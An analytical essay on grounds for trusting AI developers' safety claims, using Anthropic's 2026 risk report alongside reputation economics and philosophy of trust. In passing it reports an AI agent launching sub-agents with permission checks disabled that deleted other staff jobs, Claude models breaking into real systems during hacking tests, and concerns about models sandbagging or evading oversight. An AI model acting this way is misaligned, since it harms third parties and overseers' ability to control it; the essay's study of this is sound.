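# Verification and Reputation as Grounds for Trusting AI Developers' Safety Claims

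## What AI developers ask outsiders to believe

Frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI models, regularly publish statements about how safe their work is. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its 186-page *Risk Report* on August 14, 2026. The report puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models at "low", but outsiders can see only part of the evidence for that rating.

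The rating is a safety claim, which is a developer's statement about a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, or about the developer's own practices or future conduct. Someone who cannot examine the evidence might still have grounds for believing the claim. The first is the developer's reputation, which is what others expect of it based on its past conduct, and which bad behaviour can destroy. The second is a commitment, a promise about future conduct that is credible to the extent that breaking it would harm the developer or be impossible. The third is verification, which means gathering evidence for or against the claim without relying on the developer's word.

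### What the "low" rating covers

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do about them. A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much risk its models pose, with the evidence for it. Anthropic publishes risk reports under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

*When is misalignment just a bug* defines an AI system as aligned if it reliably does what the people it works for intend. Anthropic uses a narrower sense of misalignment, which the blogger thezvi examines in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company applies the word to a single computation inside a model. The computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), and if it could plausibly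 influence the output. It does not have to be observable. The definition therefore covers a model that schemes silently and then gives a harmless-looking answer, but not one that writes sloppy code by honest mistake.

The worry is that a model with wide access inside a company or a government could use it to do lasting damage. Anthropic lists eight pathways, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden flaws in code that would help a later misaligned model, and a model copying itself out of the company's computers. For misalignment that nobody put there on purpose, it splits the risk into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across many inputs, and unknown misalignment that would show up only in particular circumstances. It then treats each part as a product:

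risk = (probability that the misalignment occurs) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of that harm that nobody prevents)

The three products add up to the total. As thezvi points out, this is true by definition, and it is far from clear how anyone would calculate it. Anthropic estimates the factors in words. For instance, it calls widespread, unknown severe misalignment "very unlikely" and harm from it only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

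Much of the argument depends on the first of the report's eight numbered claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade Anthropic's oversight on purpose. If the models had such capabilities, a lack of alarming findings would prove little, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail. Its evidence is that the models do poorly on tests of reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. One objection, from thezvi, is that a model good at all this might also be good at spotting a test, though thezvi still thinks the claim is probably true for now.

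Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" mainly because of an experiment that somebody else ran. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that models acted against real targets on the live internet in ten of the runs, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with its normal safeguards off, accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic raised the rating before it had read the transcripts, and conceded that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". That is to its credit, but it also means that the published rating depends on a judgement call made on top of the formula. thezvi also points out that the report's eighth claim already puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at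 "low", so the overall rating could hardly be lower than that.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) still rated it "very low", under the heading "Sabotage". On June 25, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (a system card is the document that accompanies a model's release). The summary had given the alignment risk as "low", while the body of the text had "very low". Outsiders could not have worked out from the models' behaviour which was the error. Seven weeks later, in August, the official rating was "low", but the heading was now "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", so this rating and February's may not cover quite the same ground.

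### Four kinds of safety claim

The August rating bundles together statements about quite different things, and different evidence bears on each.

| What the claim is about | Example from Anthropic | Evidence that bears on it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do or tends to do | Claude models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Test results, transcripts, how hard the testers tried | The developer; outsiders in part, once the model is on sale |
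| Whether safeguards work | Extra safeguards stop Claude Fable 5.1 from doing certain biology and hacking tasks | Attempts to break the safeguards; logs of when they were running | Outsiders can try to break them; the developer has the logs |
| What the company does internally | Automated monitors check staff's use of Claude | Logs, access records, interviews with employees | The developer, unless it lets someone in |
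| What the company will do | It will publish further risk reports | Past conduct; what breaking the promise would cost | Nobody in full; the developer knows its own plans best |

Test scores make claims about what a model can do look easier to check than they are, because a low score may only mean that the testers did not try very hard. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects cases from that year's models. Meta had concluded from some hacking tests that a model was not dangerous. Other researchers reran the tests with a better set-up, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion turned out to be correct, but its tests did not support it. Google DeepMind raised a score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 just by counting several attempts at each task instead of one. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four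 biology tests, yet OpenAI judged it below the danger threshold and did not explain what result would have changed that judgment.

Anthropic's August report does better than that, because it sets out its premises and lists ways they could be wrong. One is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic fears a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, and that researchers would struggle to tell this apart from a real limitation. Short tests may also miss behaviour that appears only over long tasks or repeated interactions, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

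Safeguards differ in that anyone can test them. The claim about Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and a customer can ask the model for something dangerous and see whether it refuses, but cannot see whether the safeguard is running for other users. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers were not running for the contractors who rate Claude's answers. Around 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. The setting that turned the classifiers off also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. For those eleven months, anyone who believed the classifiers covered all of Claude's users was wrong, apparently including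 Anthropic. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

Internal practice is even harder to see from outside. In one case from the August report, an employee gave an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, an open-ended job on a sensitive computing cluster. Nobody was logging or monitoring that employee's use of AI. The agent started further agents with their permission checks off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs, which staff discovered from the damage. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but admits that it cannot confirm this because there is no record. The public version of the report leaves out the specific weaknesses in the company's monitoring. This is reasonable, since publishing them might teach future models how to evade the monitoring, but it prevents readers from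 judging how bad the weaknesses are.

Outsiders given inside access face the same limit when they publish. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let it state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work", in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR staff also reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, working only from the company's internal copy (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's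 Risk Report*, 2026).

Outsiders cannot yet test a developer's promises about what it will do. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, whatever its rivals did. Version 3 dropped that commitment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin holds the change against the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends it as necessary flexibility. Whoever is right, readers of the old version had no log or test score that could show whether the pledge would last. Anthropic can also change the new version at any time, which is why thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "the central principle is trust".

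### Claims that a buyer may never be able to check

Economists call this information asymmetry, where one side of a deal knows more than the other about what is on offer. George Akerlof explained in 1970 how it affects the market for used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. A developer that spends heavily on safety has a similar problem if customers cannot tell its models from those of a careless rival. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more would only partly help. Many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and public documents rarely reveal whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

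How much the asymmetry matters depends on when, if ever, the buyer can learn the product's quality. Phillip Nelson, also in 1970, separated search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying (the style of a dress), from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them (the taste of a brand of tinned tuna). In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased and has to take the surgeon's word that the operation was necessary.

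An AI model has qualities of all three sorts. Its price is a search quality, and its skill at writing code is an experience quality, which a programmer can judge in an afternoon. A low risk of catastrophe is a credence quality, because people learn little about it even from years of use. Suppose one developer's models have a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 1% chance. A year without catastrophe is then 99.99% likely for the first and 99% likely for the second. An observer who watches one of these developers, and starts out 50% confident that it is the safer one, would be about 50.2% confident after a year without catastrophe. Reaching odds of two to one would take about 70 such years, which is longer than any developer sells the same model.

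Customers notice when safety measures get in their way. Amodei says that biologists joke about how restrictive Claude's classifiers are, and that competitors sometimes advertise their own permissiveness to win those customers. Buyers experience needless refusals but don't see the attacks that refusals prevent, so competition for their money will tend to reward developers more for avoiding needless refusals than for preventing attacks.

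The comparison with the surgeon is imperfect because a developer can honestly make a false safety claim. Darby and Karni's expert generally knows the truth and may choose to hide it, but Anthropic did not know that its contractors' classifiers were off, and it cannot say for sure what its job-deleting agent was trying to do.

Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought anything. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents, reported by Anthropic in July 2026, in which Claude models got into real computer systems through a misconfigured test environment during hacking tests. The owners of those systems had not signed up for the tests, and even a customer with perfect information would have little selfish reason to pay to protect them.

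### Who relies on the claims

A business that uses Claude has to decide how much of its systems and data the model can access. Anthropic is also moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests. Customers who had arranged for it to keep no data must decide whether a safety benefit they cannot observe is worth the loss of privacy. Investors have to value the company, which was preparing its stock market debut in November 2026, and insurers have to decide whether to cover the damage if a model goes wrong.

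In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. A competitor deciding whether to go along needs to know whether Anthropic and the others are really slowing, but the evidence that might persuade it to hold back could also help it go faster. Competitors are the reason for much of the secrecy, and Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

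The public has to decide how much of this risk to tolerate, and can act on that decision mostly through governments. Governments must choose whether to restrict a model, write new rules or leave companies to police themselves, as the Trump administration has encouraged them to do. They often start from the same published claims as everyone else. On August 10, 2026, a group of US lawmakers wrote to Amodei about the three break-ins and complained that Anthropic had not yet released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic's answers did not satisfy them. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar lists the questions still open, including whether the company, having reviewed 141,006 test runs, could now affirm that there had been no other incidents.

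## Whether trust is a judgement of competence under uncertainty

Customers, investors and governments who rely on a safety claim have to act before they know whether it is true, and people usually call this trust. Many social scientists treat trust as an estimate of how likely someone is to do what one hopes. On the simplest version of that view, a developer earns trust by being good at its job. Many philosophers reply that trusting people involves more than predicting what they will do. Which view is right affects what evidence should persuade an outsider, because good test results can show that a developer is competent but reveal little about its motives.

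### Trust as a bet

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave a well-known version of the first view in 1988. *Moral and Amoral Conceptions of Trust, with an Application in Organizational Ethics* (Cohen and Dienhart, 2012) quotes his definition, on which calling someone trustworthy means that the probability of their doing something that helps us, or at least does not harm us, is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them. Bocconi FinTech Lab's *The role of trust in economics and finance* gives a fuller wording, in which the probability is subjective and the truster forms it before they can monitor the action, or regardless of whether they will ever be able to. Trust in this sense comes in degrees, and two people with different information can reasonably differ in how much they trust the same company.

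The American sociologist James Coleman added a rule for when to act on the estimate. *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (Coleman, 1982) starts with a story about Hambros, a London merchant bank. One Friday afternoon a Norwegian shipowner telephoned to say that an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash, and that a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. The manager arranged the payment within minutes, with nothing in writing. He later described such decisions as an equation with one unknown: "Will it work out?"

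Coleman treats the decision as a bet. Let p be the chance that the other party honours the trust, G what the truster gains in that case, and L what the truster loses otherwise. The expected result of trusting is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

p / (1 − p) > L / G

At p = 0.99 the left side is 0.99 / 0.01, or 99, so the bet is worth taking only if the possible loss is less than 99 times the possible gain. Coleman does not say what Hambros expected to earn from the shipowner's future business. The manager needed to be about 91% confident of getting the money back if the expected earnings were £20,000, and just over 99% confident if they were £2,000.

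The rule also explains when more information is worth having. According to Coleman, the truster looks for information to move the estimate of p away from the point where the decision could go either way. A customer who needs 95% confidence and already has 99.9% gains nothing from another reassuring safety report, but might gain a great deal from an alarming one.

### When the loss is very large, or falls on someone else

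Rearranged, the rule requires p to be greater than L / (L + G). If the loss from a catastrophe would be a million times the truster's potential gain, the chance of it has to be below about one in a million. It is very hard to be that sure on the basis of an argument, because the argument might be wrong. Suppose a careful analysis puts the risk at one in ten million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, which is ten times too high, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. This is a problem for an argument like the one in Anthropic's August risk report, which depends heavily on the claim about covert capabilities.

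Coleman's rule also assumes that the truster is risk-neutral. This is a fair approximation for a bank that makes thousands of loans, since the profits on good loans cover the losses on bad ones. It is much less accurate when the loss could be catastrophic, because there may be no later chance to recover. A risk-averse truster will require a higher p than the formula gives.

The formula applies to a single truster who would receive the gain and bear the loss. Suppose a business gains $10,000 a year from using a model and would lose $1 million if the model caused a catastrophe. The loss is 100 times the gain, so the business needs to be a little over 99% confident. A neighbour who would lose the same $1 million, but gains only $10 a year through slightly cheaper goods, needs to be more than 99.999% confident. If both read the same evidence and put p at 99.9%, the business should go ahead and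 the neighbour should want it to stop, even though they agree about how trustworthy the developer is.

For someone who gains nothing, no probability short of certainty is enough. The owners of the computer systems that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's tests were roughly in this position. Coleman describes placing trust as a voluntary act in which the truster puts resources at someone else's disposal, and these owners had made no such choice. Imposing a risk on bystanders can still be acceptable, as it is with driving, but that depends not only on p but also on fairness, consent and compensation, which Coleman's rule does not cover. A government could apply the rule to the country's total gains and losses, but the totals would not show that some people get most of the gains while others bear much of the risk.

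### What the estimate is about

Gambetta's probability can be high for many reasons. The Hambros manager had to believe that the shipowner was both honest and able to repay. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) divides the judgement into three parts. Ability is skill in the matter at hand, benevolence is wanting to do well by the truster, and integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. The paper treats these as reasons for trust, and defines trust itself as a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party whether or not one can monitor or control it. So a customer could rate a developer highly on all three and still not trust it with a hospital's computer systems.

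The philosopher Onora O'Neill uses a slightly different list. In the British Academy's *Trust, Trustworthiness, Transparency*, which deals with trust in business, she says that judging trustworthiness means judging honesty, competence and reliability. The Research Excellence Framework's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work, adds that people have to judge these in specific matters. A company may be excellent at training models but poor at measuring their risks, or reliable in running a service but not in keeping promises. O'Neill's list leaves out benevolence, which makes it easier to apply to companies, since a company can be honest, competent and reliable without caring about anyone.

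Other writers look for the motive behind the behaviour. The political scientist Russell Hardin held that people are trustworthy when it is in their own interest to take the truster's interests into account, usually because they want the relationship to continue. He called this encapsulated interest. It allows trust between parties who feel no affection for each other, such as most companies and their customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* raises an objection with the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well, but only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He serves the interests he must serve to keep them, but ignores their interest in not being objectified, which they do not know he is violating. *Trust* concludes that he is reliable but not trustworthy.

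An AI developer that wants to keep a customer has a reason to look after whatever the customer can notice, but much less reason to protect a credence quality such as a low risk of catastrophe.

### An able developer with a motive, and a sincere one with weak tests

Trusting a developer's safety claims involves judging its honesty as well as its competence, so the narrowest version of the estimate view, that trust is a judgement of competence alone, is wrong. A developer with excellent tests may have a reason to understate the results, such as an approaching stock market debut. Another may report everything honestly but have no good way to measure the risk.

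Suppose 200 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. Good tests flag 95% of the dangerous models and clear 95% of the safe ones. Weak tests flag only 60% of the dangerous models and clear only 60% of the safe ones. The able developer with a motive reports half of its alarming results as reassuring. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them.

| Developer | Dangerous models it calls safe | Safe models it calls safe | Chance that a model it calls safe is dangerous | Largest loss worth risking, as a multiple of the gain |
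|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | – | – | 20% | 4 |
| Good tests, honest | 10 | 760 | 1.3% | 76 |
| Good tests, hides half of its alarming results | 105 | 780 | 12% | 7.4 |
| Weak tests, honest | 80 | 480 | 14% | 6 |

In this example, an outsider learns about equally little when either of the two flawed developers says "safe". More competence would hardly help the one that hides results. If its tests were perfect but it still hid half of the bad news, the last figure would rise only from 7.4 to 8. If it hid all of the bad news, an outsider would learn nothing from its statements, however good its tests were. Better tests would make the honest developer's statements much more informative, but promises of even greater honesty would not.

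Competence and honesty are more like factors to be multiplied than scores to be added, so a high level of one does not simply make up for a low level of the other. O'Neill applies this point to friendship in her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, joking that she doesn't think she has many friends who are competent and reliable but extremely dishonest.

Real developers probably fall between the two cases. Every frontier developer has commercial reasons to prefer a reassuring answer, and none can measure the risk of catastrophe well. These problems make each other worse. A developer has to lie to understate a risk when the evidence is clear, but when the evidence is ambiguous it only has to choose the more comfortable of two reasonable readings, and may not notice that it has. O'Neill's BBC essay *A Point of View* warns that untrustworthy people will withhold or fiddle the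 evidence, but comfortable readings can produce much the same distortion without anyone meaning to deceive.

An honest developer with weak tests can still help by saying how weak they are, as Anthropic did with its job-deleting agent. Such an admission has some downside for the developer, so it is some evidence of honesty. It also gives outsiders reason not to rely much on the result.

### Betrayal and disappointment

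The argument so far has added honesty and motive to competence, but it still treats trust as an estimate. The moral philosopher Annette Baier thought that this misses what trust is. Her *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) starts from the difference between trusting people and merely relying on them, which is that someone who trusts can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours, for example, are said to have set their clocks by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never undertaken to keep time for them.

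Baier explains trust as reliance on another person's goodwill. Her example is a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers who still have to buy there may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profits, or on the poisoner's fear of the new security guards. They may also trust the shopkeeper to want them not to come to harm, at least where that doesn't cut into profits. Trust in her sense leaves the other person some discretion, but a babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it. Baier's later lectures, *Trust*, count belief in the other person's competence as part of trust, along with belief in their goodwill, so she adds to the competence view rather than rejecting it.

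There are good objections to making goodwill the test of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people seem to trust strangers without assuming any goodwill. It also cites Richard Holton's observation that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

The philosopher Katherine Hawley based her account of trust on commitment, rather than on goodwill as Baier did. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) illustrates this with an office worker who brings no lunch because a colleague always brings too much. The worker relies on the leftovers but does not trust the colleague to provide them. That changes if the colleague promises to bring lunch for two. Hawley also counts commitments that are implicit, unwelcome or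 simply part of a role. The person must act in line with the commitment, but need not act because of it.

The commitment account suits AI developers better than Baier's does, since outsiders can read a published safety framework more easily than they can judge goodwill. But a vague or implicit commitment may be little help in predicting what the other party will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Andrew Kirton's counterexample of a sailor in the water after his ship had sunk. He trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, because the officers were fairly safe on lifeboats. The rescuers followed their duty, and he felt betrayed even though they had done what they were committed to doing.

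Cohen and Dienhart object that Coleman's account of trust as a bet cannot explain betrayal. They once bet on the Seattle Mariners to win baseball's World Series, and the team lost without wronging them. Likewise, they argue, if the Hambros manager was only placing a bet and the shipowner failed to repay, the manager would have lost his bet, but the shipowner would not have betrayed his trust. In their view, trusting someone invites them to take on an obligation, which begins when they accept.

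Someone who holds the estimate view can accept much of this. Cohen and Dienhart agree that borrowers are generally obliged to repay loans. The shipowner would therefore have done wrong by defaulting, whatever the manager thought. A developer that breaks a published promise likewise wrongs the people it made the promise to, including those who never believed it. So the wrong can come from the broken promise, and a theory of trust doesn't have to explain it.

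Motives also matter for prediction. A shopkeeper who protects the food only because a guard is watching will probably stop when the guard leaves, while one who cares about the customers probably won't. Goodwill is therefore evidence about how someone will behave when nobody is checking, which is the behaviour outsiders know least about in AI developers. In Robbins's (2016) modern version of this position, trust is a belief about another person's trustworthiness in a particular matter when the outcome is unknown. He separates this belief from the decision to take a risk, so on his view a bank can trust a shipowner completely and still refuse to lend because the sum is too large.

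I find this reply convincing about whether to rely on a developer, but less convincing about what happens afterwards. After losing a bet, people can revise their estimate and bet differently next time, but when someone breaks their trust, they can also demand an explanation and some kind of repair. US lawmakers wanted answers from Anthropic about the three break-ins. Those answers would help them predict what the company will do, but in their letters the lawmakers also treat it as owing them an account of what it did.

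Trusting someone can also change how they behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls one form of this "therapeutic trust", and gives the example of parents who leave teenagers in charge of the house, half expecting trouble, in the hope that the teenagers will grow more responsible. An estimate can allow for this by making p depend on whether one trusts. But therapeutic trust suits cases where the first few failures are tolerable, so it is a poor way to deal with a risk of catastrophe.

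### Whether a company can be trusted at all

Baier and Hawley developed their accounts mainly for people, and Hawley doubted that they apply to groups. According to Bennett, she thought that an organisation's internal processes produce its statements, and that these are not freely chosen words that the organisation stands behind. She also thought resentment, the normal response to betrayal, makes sense only towards the individuals in a group or towards society at large. BP's negligence caused the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and killed 11 workers, but it was hardly a personal slight, and a corporation cannot feel guilty about it.

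Bennett grants much of the point about resentment but argues that trust does not depend on it. Trust requires that an organisation be able to take on commitments, act on them, and respond to reasons other people give it. A company that runs a factory takes on legal duties about pollution simply by operating it. It can work out what those duties require and change its practices when someone shows it that it is falling short. The company's commitments are not just those of its staff. An institution can keep its commitments through a complete change of personnel, and an institution full of honest people can break them because its bureaucracy gets in their way. Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters may be an example of such a bureaucratic failure, since the company's failure to notice does not necessarily mean that any employee acted in bad faith.

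Writers on politics and business have reached similar positions. *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) argues that judging politicians and officials depends mainly on what commitments they have and whether they are meeting them, and less on whether they are motivated to serve one's interests. Clark (2024), in a doctoral thesis on business, concludes that a company can be trustworthy if it responds properly to people's reliance on it.

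This seems to me the most useful form of the philosophers' view for judging developers. It is hard to know what it would mean for Google or OpenAI to have goodwill towards a stranger, and harder still to find evidence of it. Outsiders can at least ask what a company has committed to do, whether it is organised so that it can do it, and how it responds when somebody shows it a failure. People can also rely on a company without trusting it. Bennett gives the example of someone who disapproves of drug companies that care only about profit but counts on that motive to get a Covid vaccine produced quickly.

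### Being trusted, deserving it, and being checked

Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the party one trusts, and either can exist without the other. Coleman presents survey results on how many Americans had "a great deal of confidence" in the people running nine kinds of institution. Between about 1966 and 1976, confidence fell for seven of the nine, including major companies, the military and Congress, while it held roughly steady for the press and rose only for television news. These figures alone don't show whether the institutions had become worse or the public had become better at judging them, in which case the fall in trust would have been an improvement.

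Relying on an AI system is also different from trusting it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews the psychology of trust in AI systems, rather than in the companies that make them. In one cross-cultural study, people reported trusting AI advisers less than human ones on moral questions, but changed their judgements by similar amounts whichever had advised them. So the use of AI by more than a billion people does not show that they trust its developers, and it is even weaker evidence that the developers deserve trust.

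O'Neill advises putting "trustworthiness before trust". On her view, it is a mistake to ask how to raise trust in AI companies, because more trust would be harmful if the companies did not deserve it. Outsiders need a way to tell which companies deserve trust, though she doubts that many of the accountability systems built for this purpose have helped. Even careful judgement can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which is rational given the evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose object is in fact trustworthy. A customer who read Anthropic's documents in 2025 and concluded that its filters covered all users might have been justified, but was mistaken.

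Several of these accounts define trust partly by the absence of checking. Gambetta's truster makes the estimate before monitoring is possible, or regardless of whether it is, and many philosophers hold that someone who watches another person closely enough has stopped trusting them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* leaves open whether trust ends beyond some threshold of vigilance.

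In Bennett's example, a resident who hears rumours that a local factory is polluting the water can take the company's word that it isn't, read the evidence the company sends to the regulator, or test the waste water. Taking the company's word requires trusting it, while testing the water does not, because the company did not choose what the water contains. Reading the evidence requires some trust, since the numbers may be informative but the company decided which ones to collect and send. A developer's risk report is like the evidence sent to the regulator. An outsider's attempt to break a model's safeguards is like testing the water, but it checks only part of the system at one time.

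Most people can't run such tests, so they rely on someone who can. Coleman calls this person an intermediary, and distinguishes advisers from guarantors. When Hambros asked an Amsterdam bank to pay the shipyard, Hambros acted as a guarantor and would have owed the £200,000 if the shipowner had defaulted. An adviser who turns out to be wrong loses only credibility. An evaluator that publishes an opinion on a developer's models is normally an adviser. Someone who accepts its opinion needs less trust in the developer, but has to trust the evaluator's judgement, and still has to trust the developer about whatever the evaluator didn't see.

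A checked claim therefore still requires trust to the extent that the check left something out. If a test settled a claim completely, nothing would be left to estimate and the word "trust" would no longer apply. No current test of a frontier model comes close to that, and no test can settle in advance what a company will do next year.

Most of these objections do not refute the view that trust is an estimate under uncertainty, at least as a guide to when one should rely on someone, but the view that it is an estimate of competence holds only for some claims. If a developer says that its model cannot help to build a biological weapon, and outsiders can rerun the tests, the main uncertainty is whether anyone's tests are good enough. If the developer says that its staff follow its security rules, its honesty matters as much as its skill. If it promises to stop training when a model becomes too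 dangerous, it may be able to stop, but the doubt is whether it will still want to when stopping means falling behind a rival.

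## How reputation supports a safety claim

A developer's reputation could ease doubts about its honesty and its promises in two ways. Its past conduct may show what kind of company it is, and its good name may be worth too much to risk on a false claim. Economists developed both ideas around 1980 in models of shops and consumer goods.

### Past conduct as evidence

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) study a chain store with a monopoly in many towns. A rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the rival opens, the chain can either share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. Sharing is more profitable in any single town, but a price war might scare off later rivals.

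If everyone knows that price wars cost the chain money, its threat to start one does not work. In the last town, the chain has no future rivals to scare, so it will share the market. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore gains it nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

The result changes if the rivals think there is even a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. Suppose they put that chance at 10%, and that a rival gains half a unit from a shared market and loses half a unit in a fight. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, all but the last three rivals then stay away, however many there are. Until only four towns are left, even a chain that hates price wars would fight any challenger, because a single retreat would reveal that it hates them. Rivals would learn nothing from such a fight, since both kinds of chain would fight. With four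 towns left, a chain that hates price wars would fight a challenger with a probability of about 78%. With three left, the probability drops to one third, and a rival who saw the chain fight would raise the 10% estimate to 25%.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) defines a player's reputation as the beliefs others hold about its unknown characteristics and use to predict what it will do. A firm will pay more to keep its reputation the longer it expects to use it and the more it cares about future profits.

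In AI, the two kinds of chain correspond to a developer that cares about safety for its own sake and one that cares only about profit. As long as a good reputation is profitable, the profit-driven developer can publish the same reports as the other and make some of the same sacrifices. Its good conduct is therefore fair evidence of how it will behave while reputation remains profitable, but poor evidence of how it will behave once it thinks the contest is nearly over. Some people inside the companies may already think it is. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that many colleagues now talk about self-improving models in the language of an endgame, according to Newsit's *Σάλος με παραίτηση ερευνητή από την Anthropic*.

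### Reputation as something to lose

A company with no scruples may still tell the truth if lying would cost it more than it gains. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assume that managers place no value on honesty, that no court enforces their promises, and that every customer hears at once when a firm cheats. Even then, customers can keep a firm honest only if it earns a premium that it would lose when they left, because a firm that only covers its costs loses nothing by their leaving. Klein and Leffler credit the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earn more than other workers of equal skill because people trust them with precious metals.

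In a simple version for AI, a developer earns a profit of π every year for as long as outsiders trust it. A false safety claim would bring in an extra g now. A dollar next year is worth δ dollars to the developer today, so its future profits are worth

V = δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ / (1 − δ)

Suppose outsiders discover the lie with probability d, and the developer then loses all of V. Honesty is worth V, and lying is worth g + (1 − d)V on average. Honesty therefore pays when

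dV ≥ g

If π is 10 and δ is 0.9, then V is 90. A lie that gains 30 does not pay if the chance of discovery is at least one third. If δ is 0.5, V is only 10, and the lie pays even when discovery is certain.

A developer with patient managers can still have a low δ if they doubt that its reputation will matter for long. If they value next year's money at 95% of this year's but see only a 53% chance that the developer's reputation will still matter by then, its δ is about 0.5 (0.95 × 0.53).

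| Situation | Loss if outsiders discover the lie | Chance of discovery needed to deter a gain of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| π = 10, δ = 0.9 | 90 | 33% |
| Discovery comes five years later | 53 | 56% |
| Discovery comes ten years later | 31 | 96% |
| Only half of the profits disappear | 45 | 67% |
| Five developers share the blame equally | 18 | No chance is high enough |
| δ = 0.5 | 10 | No chance is high enough |

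A company's reputation supports its safety claims to the extent that the company would lose value if it lost that reputation. Klein and Leffler distinguish assets that a firm could sell or use elsewhere from those that have value only while customers trust it, such as money already spent on building a brand. By this reasoning, a developer's stock of chips offers outsiders little assurance, because another company would buy the chips even if the developer lost its reputation.

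Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculates how large the premium must be to deter a seller from "milking" its reputation, which means cutting quality, charging the old price until buyers notice, and then leaving the market. Suppose a careful product costs 100 to make, a careless one costs 60, and the interest rate is 10% per period. Shapiro's formulas give a premium of 4 if buyers learn the truth after one period, and about 64 if they learn it after ten. If buyers have only a 1% chance per period of noticing, the premium must be 400, four times the cost of making the careful product. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of a quality that buyers struggle to detect even after purchase.

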